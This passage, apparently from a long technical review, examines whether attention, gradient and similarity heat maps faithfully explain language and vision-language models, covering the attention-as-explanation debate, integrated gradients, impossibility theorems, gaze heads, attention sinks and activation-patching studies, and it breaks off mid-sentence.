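Jain and Wallace also found that attention weights agreed only weakly with gradients. On film reviews, the rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was about 0.65 in a simpler model that did not mix information between words before the attention layer. Much of the disagreement seems to come from this mixing rather than from attention itself.

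Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed items from the attention layer by setting their weights to zero, instead of rearranging the weights. They rescaled the remaining weights to add up to one and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Some of their models attended to whole sentences, typically ten or fewer per text. For these models, in 84 to 90 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, removing neither the most attended sentence nor a random one changed the decision.

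If a classifier's decision survives the removal of one item with high attention, that is weaker evidence against attention than it sounds. When three sentences in a post mention football, the classifier can lose any one of them and still recognise the topic. Serrano and Smith acknowledged this and also removed items one after another until the decision changed. In every model that combined information across words or sentences before the attention layer, removing items in order of gradient needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as removing them in order of attention did. Ranking items by the product of gradient and attention often required slightly fewer removals still.

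These results count against raw attention maps but give some support to gradient-weighted ones, since AG-CAM and the rules of Chefer and colleagues use the same product of attention and gradient. In the models without any mixing, however, raw attention did about as well as gradients or better.

### What the reply defended

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the comparison with gradients convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights. A trained part of the model computes the attention weights, but Jain and Wallace had replaced them separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a prediction can have several explanations, so attention can be "an explanation; not the explanation".

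They ran four tests on the same kind of recurrent model. To see whether the models needed attention, they trained versions that gave every word equal weight. On news articles, the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 at best, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960. Experiments on attention reveal little about a task like this, which the model can do without it. On the diabetes records, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706.

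Next, they trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. For patients without diabetes, these models already attended to quite different words, so the alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found are less remarkable in those cases. On short sentences from film reviews, attention varied much less between models.

For the other two tests, Wiegreffe and Pinter first trained a complete model, called an adversary, to match the original's output while attending to different words. This partly succeeded. On film reviews, one adversary reached an F1 score of 0.906, against 0.902 for the original, and its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of 0.69. They then gave the attention weights from different models to a simple network that processes each word without its context. The original model's weights helped this network, which would not be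 expected if attention weights were arbitrary.

| Weights given to the simple network | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original model's attention | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary's attention | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

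The original weights helped more than the weights the simple network learned on its own, and on three of the four tasks the adversary's weights were much worse. So the original attention contained information about which words mattered, and the alternatives usually lost it.

Whether attention counts as an explanation depends on the definition. If an explanation only has to be plausible, a rival explanation doesn't refute it. If it has to be faithful, Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that very different weights for the same prediction are a problem, and they found such weights themselves. Their reply supports treating attention as a source of information about a model, but not the stronger claim that a person can look at one heat map and see what the prediction depended on.

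*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to explain predictions. Both sides of the debate wanted to know which inputs mattered most for a prediction, and other methods, many of them based on gradients, are designed to measure that.

### From one attention layer to hundreds of heads

None of these experiments used a transformer with many layers or a model that takes images. Serrano and Smith warned that models with several heads, or with tokens that attend to one another, might behave differently.

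The problem of mixing carries over most clearly to vision-language models. The recurrent models mixed information once, before a single attention layer, while ChartGemma mixes it in the image encoder and again in every layer of the language model.

It is less clear how far the argument from alternative weights applies to vision-language models. One version of Qwen3-VL has 1,152 heads, so a single head could probably attend somewhere else without changing the answer, because other heads can supply the same information. This is a good reason to distrust a map from a single head. But the older models had no attention layer after the one that Jain and Wallace altered. In a transformer, a change in an early layer also alters the hidden states that all later layers use, so it may be much harder to rearrange the attention everywhere and still get the same answer.

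The type of output matters too. The choice between "positive" and "negative" depends on one number, which many different mixtures can produce. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in Jain and Wallace's experiments, random shuffling was much less likely to leave the output unchanged in question answering over news articles, the most open-ended task. A vision-language model chooses each token from a large vocabulary, so we can't infer from the 2019 results how many different attention patterns would produce the same answer about a chart.

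*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) concludes that neither side of the debate has definitive theoretical support. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) separates out the part of the attention weights that affects the model's output, which it calls "efficient" attention. In its experiments, an original model and its adversary had the same efficient attention even though their full weights differed. The mathematics also covers full transformers, but the experiments used an older architecture, and the paper concedes that a complete explanation would also need other parts of the model.

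*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* shows formally that when an answer token can attend to earlier text, its map can change with that text even if the image and the token stay the same. In one example, the query is about a duck's neck, but the map for the answer highlights the wing. The paper attributes such errors to words the model has already written. That may be right, but a map that changes with the text isn't necessarily unfaithful, because the model may use the image differently after different words.

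*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (2026), a paper from a workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports that an attacker can change the heat maps of CLIP-type models without changing their predictions.

### When the gradient goes flat

Gradient-weighted maps avoid part of the case against attention, because a large weight counts for little if changing it would barely affect the output. Their main weakness is saturation, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate with a function of one variable:

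*f*(*x*) = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*), so *f*(0) = 0 and *f*(2) = 1, but the gradient at *x* = 2 is 0

The function rises until *x* reaches 1 and then stays flat. The whole increase is due to *x*, but the gradient at *x* = 2 is zero, so a gradient map would attribute none of the increase to *x*.

In the same way, attention to Japan's bar might raise the score for "40" up to a point and have no effect beyond it. The gradient would then be zero, and so would its product with the attention weight. The bar would be blue on the map even if covering it would change the answer. *Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Riemann-Stieltjes Integrated Gradient-based Localization* (2022) notes that Grad-CAM has this problem too. AG-CAM avoids the flattening that occurs when a probability is close to 1, because it differentiates scores before the model converts them into probabilities, but the scores can also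 level off.

Even where a gradient isn't flat, it describes the model's behavior only very close to one input. Zachary Lipton warned in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) that changing a single pixel may produce a very different map.

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for saturation. The method starts from a baseline *x*′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and adds up the gradients on the way:

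*IG*ᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ′) ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average gradient of 0.5, multiplied by the distance of 2, gives *x* a score of 1, which is the full increase in the output.

The method has two properties that sound like guarantees. It is complete, meaning that the feature scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the real input and the baseline. It is also linear, so if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of theirs. SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, also has both properties. In its basic form, SHAP switches features from baseline to real values one at a time and averages each feature's effect over all possible orders.

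These properties don't single out one correct explanation. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to *x*₁. Changing the variables from baseline to input one at a time, and averaging each variable's effect over both possible orders, gives each variable half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result seems somewhat subjective.

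### What the impossibility theorems prove

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2024) proves that any attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity can fail to improve on random guessing when used to infer a model's behavior, such as whether a small increase in a feature would raise or lower the output.

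An invented example with one feature shows why. Two models both give 0 at the baseline *x* = 0 and 1 at the real input *x* = 2. The first rises steadily, so its slope at 2 is 0.5. The second climbs to 1.5 at *x* = 1 and then falls steadily to 1, so its slope at 2 is −0.5. Completeness requires the score of *x* to be 1 in both cases. The score alone therefore doesn't show whether a slightly larger *x* would raise or lower the output. Linearity extends the example to models that add up a separate function for each feature.

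The theorem requires a moderately rich class of models, and neural networks easily qualify. Roughly, the class must contain models that behave differently near the input but can still receive the same score because of how they behave elsewhere. Straight lines through the origin, *F*(*x*) = *wx*, do not qualify because the score determines the slope. At *x* = 2, for example, the score is 2*w*, and half of it is the slope.

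The theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues rules out a guarantee that holds for every model in the class, but it doesn't show that the method fails on any particular trained network, where it may do better than in the worst case. But their experiments on images also found results near chance.

The theorem does not rule out every use of gradients. In the invented example, the plain gradient is 0.5 for one model and −0.5 for the other, so its sign shows whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output. It would not show, for example, whether the output at 2 differs from the output at the baseline. Bilodeau and colleagues sensibly conclude that one should first define the question and then run the model repeatedly to answer it. Here, two runs, at 2 and 2.1, would be enough.

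The theorem proves nothing about attention-based maps. Raw attention weights add up to one in each head whatever the output is, so they are not complete. Doubling the score they are supposed to explain doesn't change them, so they are not linear either. AG-CAM is also not linear, because it discards negative gradients. Suppose that one attention weight has a gradient of 1 for one score and −1 for another. The first score's map contains the attention weight and the second's contains zero, but the gradient of the sum of the scores is zero, so the map for the sum is also zero. A map that falls outside the theorem still needs separate evidence that it is faithful.

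A broader result comes from *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025), which calls an explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set of functions the model could be. By this standard, a gradient is not informative if the model is known only to be differentiable, because a function with a known slope at one point can take almost any values elsewhere. SHAP is also not informative about decision trees. Stronger assumptions about the model can make such explanations informative.

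When features vary together, as neighbouring patches of an image often do, two equally good models may rely on them in opposite orders. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the programming language Lean, that a single ranking can't then be faithful to both models unless it leaves the order of these features open. The electrocardiogram study found a similar disagreement in practice. Its networks all performed well, but the maps of networks trained from different random starting values had an average correlation of only 0.52. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to learn from a map which features matter in general, but less so for someone who only asks what this copy of ChartGemma used.

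The same distinction weakens another objection. *Explainable AI needs formalization* points out that popular methods, including gradients, integrated gradients and SHAP, assign importance to variables that have no statistical connection with the right answer. Suppose one measurement contains a signal plus noise, and a second contains only the same noise. A model can recover the signal exactly by subtracting the second from the first, so it uses the second measurement even though that measurement alone is unrelated to the answer. A map that highlights the second measurement would mislead someone looking for evidence about the world, but it would be faithful to the model.

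### What researchers have learned from the maps

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, makes a more practical objection. Saliency methods can identify the features that influenced a model on individual inputs, but they are poor at predicting its behaviour on very different inputs. He thinks researchers could learn the same things by running the model on test examples and noting which features go with which outputs. He knew of no study that had compared the two approaches.

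User studies give this objection partial support. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that saliency maps helped people notice some image features that a network was sensitive to, but helped them very little in predicting its output for new images. *Attention cannot be an Explanation* (Akula and Zhu, 2022) tested whether attention maps improved people's trust in a model and their reliance on it, using only tasks in which attention agreed well with other measures of importance. It concluded that attention can't serve as an explanation. But trust is a questionable measure here, because an accurate map of a bad model should reduce trust.

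Casper names one exception, a 2022 study in which Ziegler and colleagues used word attributions to help people find inputs that a language classifier would get wrong. Casper considers this impressive because it revealed something new about the model. But the method took a lot of human work and searched only for variations on existing examples, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that it would be hard to scale up.

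The cropping experiments of Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues may be another exception. The maps showed that models often attend to the right part of an image even when they answer wrongly, which a list of wrong answers would not have revealed. However, only the enlarged crops showed that small details were the difficulty.

### What would count as an explanation

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would replace the opaque model with one whose workings people can follow, which would be hard to do for a system that answers open-ended questions about images. Most critics of the maps ask for less. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how the debate over attention led researchers to intervene on individual heads, but it still accepts attention maps as a source of hypotheses about a model.

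For the Japan chart, a simple intervention would be to redraw the bar at 60 megabits per second and leave everything else unchanged. If the model still answers "40", the height of the bar did not determine its answer, however red the bar is on the map. Researchers can also intervene inside the model by switching off a head or blocking the attention from the question to the bar. Such tests take more computation than a map, and *Attention Without Grounding* ran its models 256 times per case to cover each patch of an image in turn.

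Critics would also accept evidence from the hidden states, such as a simple classifier that could recover the height of Japan's bar from them before the model writes its answer. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models* (2026) found that hidden states predicted whether a model's answer was correct better than the sharpness of its attention maps did.

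## Does the map survive a change of layer, head, token or representation?

In ChartGemma, moving from layer 9 to layer 13 shifted the map's highlight from the outline of a pie chart to a single wedge. Both layers are reasonable choices. If reasonable settings give different maps of the same answer, anyone who wants to say what the model relied on must also say which map shows this. People who trust well-made maps expect some setting or weighting to be the right one. Those who treat reading maps as a matter of judgement choose the setting that seems most informative, and critics see the variation as another reason not to call any of the maps an explanation.

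Maps can differ because they capture different steps of the same computation, in which case they may all be accurate. They can also differ because one contains an artefact that researchers could identify and remove. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have found both.

### Heads chosen for attending to the right place

With more than a thousand heads to choose from, researchers often search for the few whose attention follows the relevant part of the image. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that averaging LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps over layers and heads gave a map too noisy to show where an object was. Some individual heads, which they call localisation heads, did much better.

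To find them, they take the attention from the last token of a written description to the image. They keep only heads that give the image a large enough share of their attention (at least 0.24 in this model), and then measure how scattered that attention is. Patches with above-average attention form clusters with their neighbours. If cluster *i* contains a share *P*ᵢ of these patches, the spatial entropy is

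*H* = −Σᵢ *P*ᵢ log *P*ᵢ

A single compact cluster gives an entropy of 0, and four equal clusters give log 4, or about 1.39. Kang and colleagues count how often each head is among the ten with the lowest entropy over 1,000 image-description pairs.

This procedure never uses the objects' true positions, but the attention maps of heads with a higher count overlapped better with the objects' outlines. Using boxes drawn from only three heads, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5 on RefCOCO, a standard test of finding an object from a description. Shikra-7B, which was trained for such tasks, scored 87.0.

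Gandikota and Bau (2026), in *Gaze Heads*, looked for heads whose attention shifts to the part of the image a question asks about. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. For each head, they measured how much attention the last prompt token gave to the panel being asked about and averaged this over the six questions. They call the 100 highest-scoring heads gaze heads.

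They then forced the gaze heads to attend to one panel and ignore the others. The model described the chosen panel in 83.1 per cent of cases, compared with 16.7 per cent expected from guessing. Forcing 100 other heads instead gave 14.6 per cent, and forcing all 1,152 heads left the model unable to write. On photographs, steering the gaze heads to an object made the model name it in 76.5 per cent of cases, against 25.9 per cent for other heads.

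Both procedures find heads that attend to the right place, but they often find different heads. Gandikota and Bau compared their top 100 gaze heads with the top 100 localisation heads and with a third set, chosen for unusually high attention to the image. Only 13 heads were in all three. They also found no comparable gaze heads in the LLaVA models they tried. In the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5, steering reached only 39.0 per cent, although localisation heads work well in that model.

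### Twelve ways to choose the heads

The two procedures differ in several respects at once, so their disagreement doesn't show which choice matters. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, varied three choices separately, mainly on Qwen3-VL-8B. They score each head by

*M* = mean over images of (1/|*Q*|) Σᵢ Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ

where *i* runs over the set *Q* of tokens whose attention counts, and *j* runs over the patches of the region in question.

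Kadir and Sonntag compared the lists of the 100 highest-scoring heads in twelve settings, one of which is the original setting for gaze heads. The settings cover every combination of question type, attention source and image set. The question is either ordinal, asking about the panel in a certain position, or referring, such as "Find the truck." The attention comes from the last prompt token, the question tokens or the tokens of the generated answer. The images are comic panels or photographs from COCO, a large public collection, arranged in strips.

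| What changes between two settings | Heads in both lists, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96 to 99 |
| The image set | median 84 (78 to 91) |
| The question type | median 55 (35 to 79) |
| The tokens whose attention counts | median 49 (36 to 79) |

The lists overlap far more than two random lists of 100 heads, which would share about nine. But the differences between them aren't noise, because the halves of the data agree almost perfectly. Someone who measured attention only from the last token would get almost the same list every time and could easily mistake it for the model's list of visual heads.

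These results concern lists of heads, not heat maps. Different sets of heads can produce similar maps, especially since every setting selects heads for attending to the same kind of target. The results do imply that a head whose map is accurate at one token may attend elsewhere at another, so one good map from a head doesn't guarantee that its other maps are good.

Kadir and Sonntag also tested whether the model's answers depend on the heads. They stopped each set of heads from attending to the image while the model answered four-option questions about what a photograph shows. They then repeated the test with an unrelated photograph that showed none of the options. The necessity score is the drop in the correct option's probability with the matching photograph, minus the drop with the unrelated photograph, so general damage to the model largely cancels out.

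With referring questions and attention from the question tokens, the score was 0.116 for heads found on comics and 0.126 for heads found on COCO. The averages for 250 random sets of heads from the same layers were 0.002 and −0.001, and both discovered sets scored higher than every random set. Ordinal questions, also with attention from the question tokens, gave smaller scores of 0.043 and 0.036. These were higher than the scores of all 20 random sets that Kadir and Sonntag drew for comparison, but they weren't significant after correction for testing twelve settings.

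None of the four sets of heads found from the last prompt token beat its random sets. The gaze-head setting scored −0.009 on comics and −0.002 on COCO. The 100 heads that attended most to images overall did no better, at −0.002, so high attention to the image is weak evidence that the model depends on a head.

The effect of masking depends on the tokens at which it is applied. When Kadir and Sonntag masked the best COCO set only at the tokens of the question and its options, the score was 0.140, as high as when they masked it everywhere. When they masked it only at the last token, the score was 0.000. In a separate test that hid either the correct cell of a picture grid or another cell, the sets from question and answer tokens scored between 0.18 and 0.38, while the sets from the last token scored at most 0.007.

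The finding about the last token doesn't hold for every model. In Qwen3.5-9B, a last-token set scored 0.223 on a collection of other tests, compared with 0.060 for one random set. Question-token sets did well on all five additional models in that comparison.

Kadir and Sonntag could not confirm that steering identifies special heads. They forced each set of heads to attend either to the cell with the correct answer or to a wrong one, and compared the probability of the correct letter. No discovered set did better than random sets from the same layers. The random sets' effects ranged from −0.34 to +0.84, so a comparison with a single random set, as in the gaze-head experiment, depends heavily on which set is chosen.

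However, Kadir and Sonntag measured letter probabilities, while in the comic experiment Gandikota and Bau judged which panel a free description matched. Kadir and Sonntag also forced attention extremely strongly, and a pilot with weaker steering suggested that several of the discovered sets do differ from random ones. Their result is a good reason to doubt the size of the contrast with random heads, but it doesn't show that gaze heads have no special role.

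### Finding a region and reading from it

*How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the gaze-head group, offers an explanation of why the choice of token matters so much. The researchers gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips in which every panel contained a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" They then used activation patching, copying parts of the model's internal state from a run on one strip and question into a run on a different strip and question. The new answer shows what the copied part contained.

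At the word "star", 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 match the requested shape with a panel. Suppose the answer is in panel 5 in one run and panel 2 in another. When Gandikota and colleagues copied the output of these heads from the first run into the second, the model gave the letter in panel 5 of the second run's image in 85.9 per cent of cases, compared with at most 0.1 per cent for random heads from the same layers. The heads therefore pass on a location, and when the researchers replaced the content that the heads took from the image but left the matching unchanged, the answer stayed the same in 95.4 per cent of cases.

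At the last token, 32 other heads in layers 19 to 34 use that location to retrieve the letter, and 23 of them are among the original 100 gaze heads. Attention maps for "star" and for the last token could therefore highlight the same panel for different reasons. At "star", the model identifies which panel the question is about, and at the last token it retrieves the letter from that panel.

This also helps explain why Kadir and Sonntag found no loss when they masked last-token heads. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the attention of their 32 heads to the image, 88.2 per cent of the answers survived. Tokens between "star" and the last token had also taken in the letter, so the model could use their copies. When the researchers blocked this route too, only 2.6 per cent of answers survived. A model may normally use a head but be able to manage without it, so a necessity score of zero doesn't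 make the head's map irrelevant.

### Attention sinks

Other differences between maps come from attention sinks. The attention weights from a token must add up to one, so a head has to distribute attention even when the other tokens contain nothing useful. In language models, much of this attention goes to tokens with little meaning, such as the marker at the beginning of the text. The value vectors of these sinks are close to zero, so attending to them adds almost nothing to the hidden state. Image tokens can become sinks too.

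Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), from the group that described localisation heads, found in *See What You Are Told* that LLaVA-1.5-7B attends strongly to a few irrelevant image patches, whichever word the map is for. The maps for "knife" and "cup" highlight the same irrelevant patches along with the relevant ones. The irrelevant patches are mostly in the background.

The hidden states of image sinks have extremely large values in two fixed dimensions, 1,415 and 2,533, as does the marker at the beginning of the text. Kang and colleagues divide the larger of these two values by the root mean square of the whole hidden state, and count a token as a sink if the result is at least 20. When they blocked text tokens from attending to the image sinks, the model's performance barely changed, but blocking the same number of random image tokens reduced it substantially.

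An attention sink can make a map misleading without affecting the model's answer. Suppose the token "Japan" has an attention weight of 0.30 on an empty corner of the chart, 0.02 on a patch showing Japan's bar, and less on every other patch. If the colours run from dark blue at zero to red at the highest weight, the corner is red and the bar is dark blue. If the corner were left out, the bar would be red at the same weight of 0.02.

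Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, studied what turns an image token into a sink in ten models. They defined a sink as an image token outside the object in question that receives at least 100 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly over the image. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four such tokens per image received 66 per cent of the attention paid to the image at the layer where sinks were strongest.

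Whether sinks appear seems to depend largely on the language model. Sinks took 2 per cent of the image's attention in InternVL3-8B and 24 per cent in InternVL3.5-8B, which has the same image encoder but a different language model.

Zhang and colleagues found that, after subtracting the average image key, the key vectors of image sinks point in nearly the same direction as the key of the text sink. This similarity identified sinks almost perfectly in all seven models that had many of them. Large hidden states, the sign that Kang and colleagues used, worked in only some model families. When Zhang and colleagues gave eight random image tokens the text sink's key, those tokens drew between 91 and 97 per cent of the image's attention, so the direction of the key is enough to create a sink.

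They then removed the sinks by moving the part of each sink's key along this direction to the middle of the range for image tokens. Most of the freed attention went back to the text sink, not to the object. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 99 per cent of answers stayed the same, but the map changed. The share of images in which the patch with the most attention was on the object in question rose from 0 to 47 per cent. In InternVL3.5-8B, it rose from 0 to 72 per cent.

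This is strong evidence against reading a raw attention map as a record of what the answer depended on, because two very different maps accompanied practically the same output. It also supports the view that researchers can repair poor maps, since the repair is based on a measurable property rather than a preference for maps that look right. But in Pixtral-12B, the strongest patch was on the object in only 16 per cent of images even after the edit.

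In the Gemma-4 models, removing the image tokens that act as sinks changed the output noticeably and didn't clean up the map. Most layers in these models let a token attend only to a limited stretch of the preceding sequence, so the question is often too far from the text sink to attend to it, and a few image tokens take over the sink's role. Unlike ordinary sinks, these tokens have value vectors of normal size, and the model uses the information in them.

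### When image information moves into the text tokens

The best layer for a map depends on when the model takes information from the image. Many studies investigate this with attention knockout. Researchers choose token pairs and layers, set the corresponding entries of the mask *M* to minus infinity, and renormalize the remaining attention weights to sum to one. If accuracy drops when text tokens can't attend to the image in some layers, the model needed the information they took from the image there.

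The layers that matter most differ between models. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that blocking attention to the relevant object reduced LLaVA's performance most in early to middle layers, and little in later ones. In InternVL, performance fell most when attention was blocked in middle to later layers. A rule such as "use a layer two thirds of the way up" could therefore suit InternVL but select too late a layer for LLaVA.

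*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) compared LLaVA with OneVision, a later model from the same family. In OneVision's layers 6 to 12, blocking attention from text to image made no difference, but removing the image tokens greatly damaged performance. The model was still processing the image in these layers and had not yet begun to pass information from it to the text tokens. A map of the text tokens' attention to the image in these layers would therefore show attention that the answers didn't need.

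When researchers block a model's usual route, the model may switch to another, a weakness of knockout that the letter experiment exposed. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, therefore relied mainly on patching. They took two images for which the same question has different answers. While Qwen3-VL-4B processed one image, they replaced the hidden states of its image tokens at a chosen layer with those from the other image. If the model then gives the other image's answer, it still uses the image tokens after that layer. They also did this with the text tokens.

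For questions about spatial relations, such as whether one object is above another, the information moved into the text tokens in the middle layers. After that, replacing the image tokens had no effect on the answer. When the model only had to name an object, the information stayed in the image tokens until it moved to the last token.

The contrast is clearest when the text tokens carry information from one image through all layers and the image tokens carry information from another. The table shows how often the answer followed the text tokens.

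| Task | Drawn shapes | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Naming an object | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Relation between two objects | 98.0% | 91.4% |
| Position of one object in the image | 0.0% | 89.9% |

The last row shows that the route can depend on the kind of image even when the task is the same. It can also depend on the instructions. When Salazar and colleagues listed the possible answers in the prompt, object naming shifted towards the route through the text tokens.

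A map of the last token's attention in a late layer may show where the model gets its answer when the question asks it to name an object. When the question is about a relation, the last token gets the answer from the words of the question, which have no place on the image. The map then shows only the attention left over for the image, though its colours look just as definite. If ChartGemma handles a comparison of two bars this way, the useful map would be one for words in the question at an earlier layer.

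Knockout alone would have missed the route the model normally used to name objects. Patching showed that this route was the last token's attention to the image, but blocking it did not reduce accuracy, because the text tokens also contained enough information to name the object and the model used them instead. Blocking the text tokens' attention to the image did reduce accuracy, by 34.9 percentage points on relations in photographs.

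Other work also found that text tokens come to carry much of the information. *How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) used a statistical method to divide the information that predicts the answer into parts specific to vision, specific to language and dependent on both. In the last layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the part specific to language dominated in all six tasks.

When the model needs the image also depends on how it answers. *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?* (Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-32B on counting questions. When the model gave only the final number, blocking the answer tokens' access to the image caused no observable loss of accuracy at any layer tested. Blocking the question tokens' access did reduce accuracy, unless the block started late, at about layer 44 for drawn scenes and layer 24 for photographs.

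The model needed the image for longer when it wrote out its reasoning first. Blocking access to the image from the start of the response reduced accuracy, but on drawn scenes the loss was small if blocking began after 64 tokens. By then the model had often written down the colours it needed. Supplying those colours in the prompt also removed the loss, while text of a similar length without them did not.

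A map for the final number can show attention the model no longer needs, whether it answers immediately or reasons first. Osaka and colleagues warn that unchanged accuracy doesn't prove the model didn't use the image, since other routes may compensate.

### Maps made from similarity

Some maps don't use attention weights or gradients at all. ColPali is a model that searches for document pages. It turns each token of a search query and each patch of a page into a vector, and scores the page by

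*LI*(*q*, *d*) = Σᵢ maxⱼ ⟨*q*ᵢ, *d*ⱼ⟩

ColPali finds the highest dot product between each query token *i* and any patch *j*, then adds up these maxima. Its heat map for a word colours each patch by similarity to that word. If all vectors have length one, the dot product is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, known as cosine similarity.

Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, argue that similarity maps can easily mislead. A patch's vector contains information from the whole image, so its similarity to a word may come from something elsewhere in the image. Similarity also differs from attention, which depends on learned queries and keys and on competition with all the other tokens. A similarity map has no direct link to the model's decision, unlike a gradient or a test that hides part of the image.

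The last point is convincing for a model that generates text, but less so for ColPali, whose score is computed from these similarities. Even there, the map can exaggerate a patch's contribution. If three patches have similarities of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.10 to a word, only the patch with 0.80 adds to the score. The map colours the patch with 0.79 almost as strongly, although lowering its similarity to zero wouldn't change the score.

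To test the maps, Zimmermann and Boussard built images with a known target patch. The simplest images are white with one black patch as the target. The next set puts a word in the target patch, another fills the other patches with a different word, and the most realistic set fills them with unrelated text. The image size matches each model's patch grid, so the target doesn't fall between cells. They put the target in every position in turn and recorded whether it received the highest similarity, how it ranked, and how far it was from the highest-scoring patch.

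Zimmermann and Boussard tested ColPali, the similar search model ColQwen and Gemma-3-4B, which is not a search model. On the white images with one black patch, ColPali never gave the black patch the highest score, wherever that patch was. An O-shaped group of patches near the bottom left behaved differently from the rest, which they traced to the image encoder. The bias in ColQwen's maps grew towards the bottom-left corner, and its accuracy on the white images ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the black patch's position.

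The maps generally became more accurate as the images came to resemble documents. A black square on a white page is an unusual target for a document search model, so failure there is weak evidence about ordinary pages. The benchmark tests plausibility under controlled conditions by measuring whether the map finds the target. It doesn't test whether the page's score depended on the highlighted patch. Still, the biases are a problem for readers. Moving a word to another part of the page can change how well the map finds it, and someone who sees only one page can't tell whether a patch is red because of its content or its position.

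### Fixing the rule in advance, or averaging

Defenders of saliency maps can reply that researchers should fix the layer, heads and token before they see any results, so that they can't pick the most convincing map afterwards. Researchers choose localisation heads this way, selecting them on one set of images and keeping the same heads for new ones. Kadir and Sonntag similarly recommend that researchers report the question type, the source of attention and the images they used to find their heads, and compare those heads with many random sets of heads.

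Zhang and colleagues show that a fixed rule can be useful. After removing the sinks, they averaged the question's attention over two layers near the middle of the model and cropped the part of the image with the highest total. When the model became uncertain during its reasoning, it received an enlarged version of this crop. On one set of detailed images, 10 per cent of the crops given to Qwen3-VL-8B missed the object, compared with 78 per cent when the same rule left the sinks in. Both rules were fixed in advance, which protects against selective reporting but does not ensure that a rule finds the object.

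A fixed rule can also suit some types of question but not others. In Qwen3-VL-4B, the last token at a late layer suits object naming but not spatial relations. A researcher could state a separate rule for each type of question, but would first need patching experiments to find which route the model takes, and those experiments would already show much of what the map was supposed to show.

The other reply is to average over many settings so that no single choice decides the result. Averaging reduces random variation, and it did little harm in the earlier cropping experiments of Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, which needed only a rough location. But it doesn't remove errors the maps share. Image sinks occupy the same places for every word, so an average over words keeps them while the highlights specific to each word fade. Averaging over heads can also hide a good map. In LLaVA-1.5, three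 heads located objects that the overall average didn't show.

Averaging also mixes different steps of the computation. In the letter experiments, a question can match several panels, for example when it is about the letter inside each star. The heads at the word "star" mark all the matching panels. The model then chooses the next panel in a separate step, which is spread over layers 20 to 25 and doesn't depend on any small set of heads. The heads at the last token only read the letter from the chosen panel. Suppose panels 1 and 3 contain stars and the model is about to name the letter in panel 1. Invented maps over three panels might be (0.5, 0, 0.5) at "star" and (1, 0, 0) at the last token. Their average, (0.75, 0, 0.25), wrongly suggests that the model relied a little on panel 3 for that letter. The model had marked panel 3 as a match but was not yet reading from it. The two separate maps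 would show this if they were labeled with the token and layers each came from.

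## Does the highlighted region cause the answer?

A map labelled with its token and layers shows where the model read at that point. Only changing the region can show whether the answer depended on it, and even that can mislead. If ChartGemma still answers "40" after someone covers Japan's bar, it may have read the bar when the bar was visible and also had the number from another source. If the answer changes, the cover itself may have caused the change, rather than the loss of the bar.

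### Deletion, insertion and occlusion

Deletion and insertion tests, which Shen used on GLIMPSE, remove patches from the image or restore them to an empty or blurred one, in the order of the map's ranking. Let *f*(*I*, *T*) be the model's confidence in its answer given image *I* and text *T*. *I*ₖ is the top fraction *k* of patches according to the map, and *I*∅ is the empty image. Ky, Ghamizi and Cordy (2026), in *Measuring Cross-Modal Synergy*, write the two scores as

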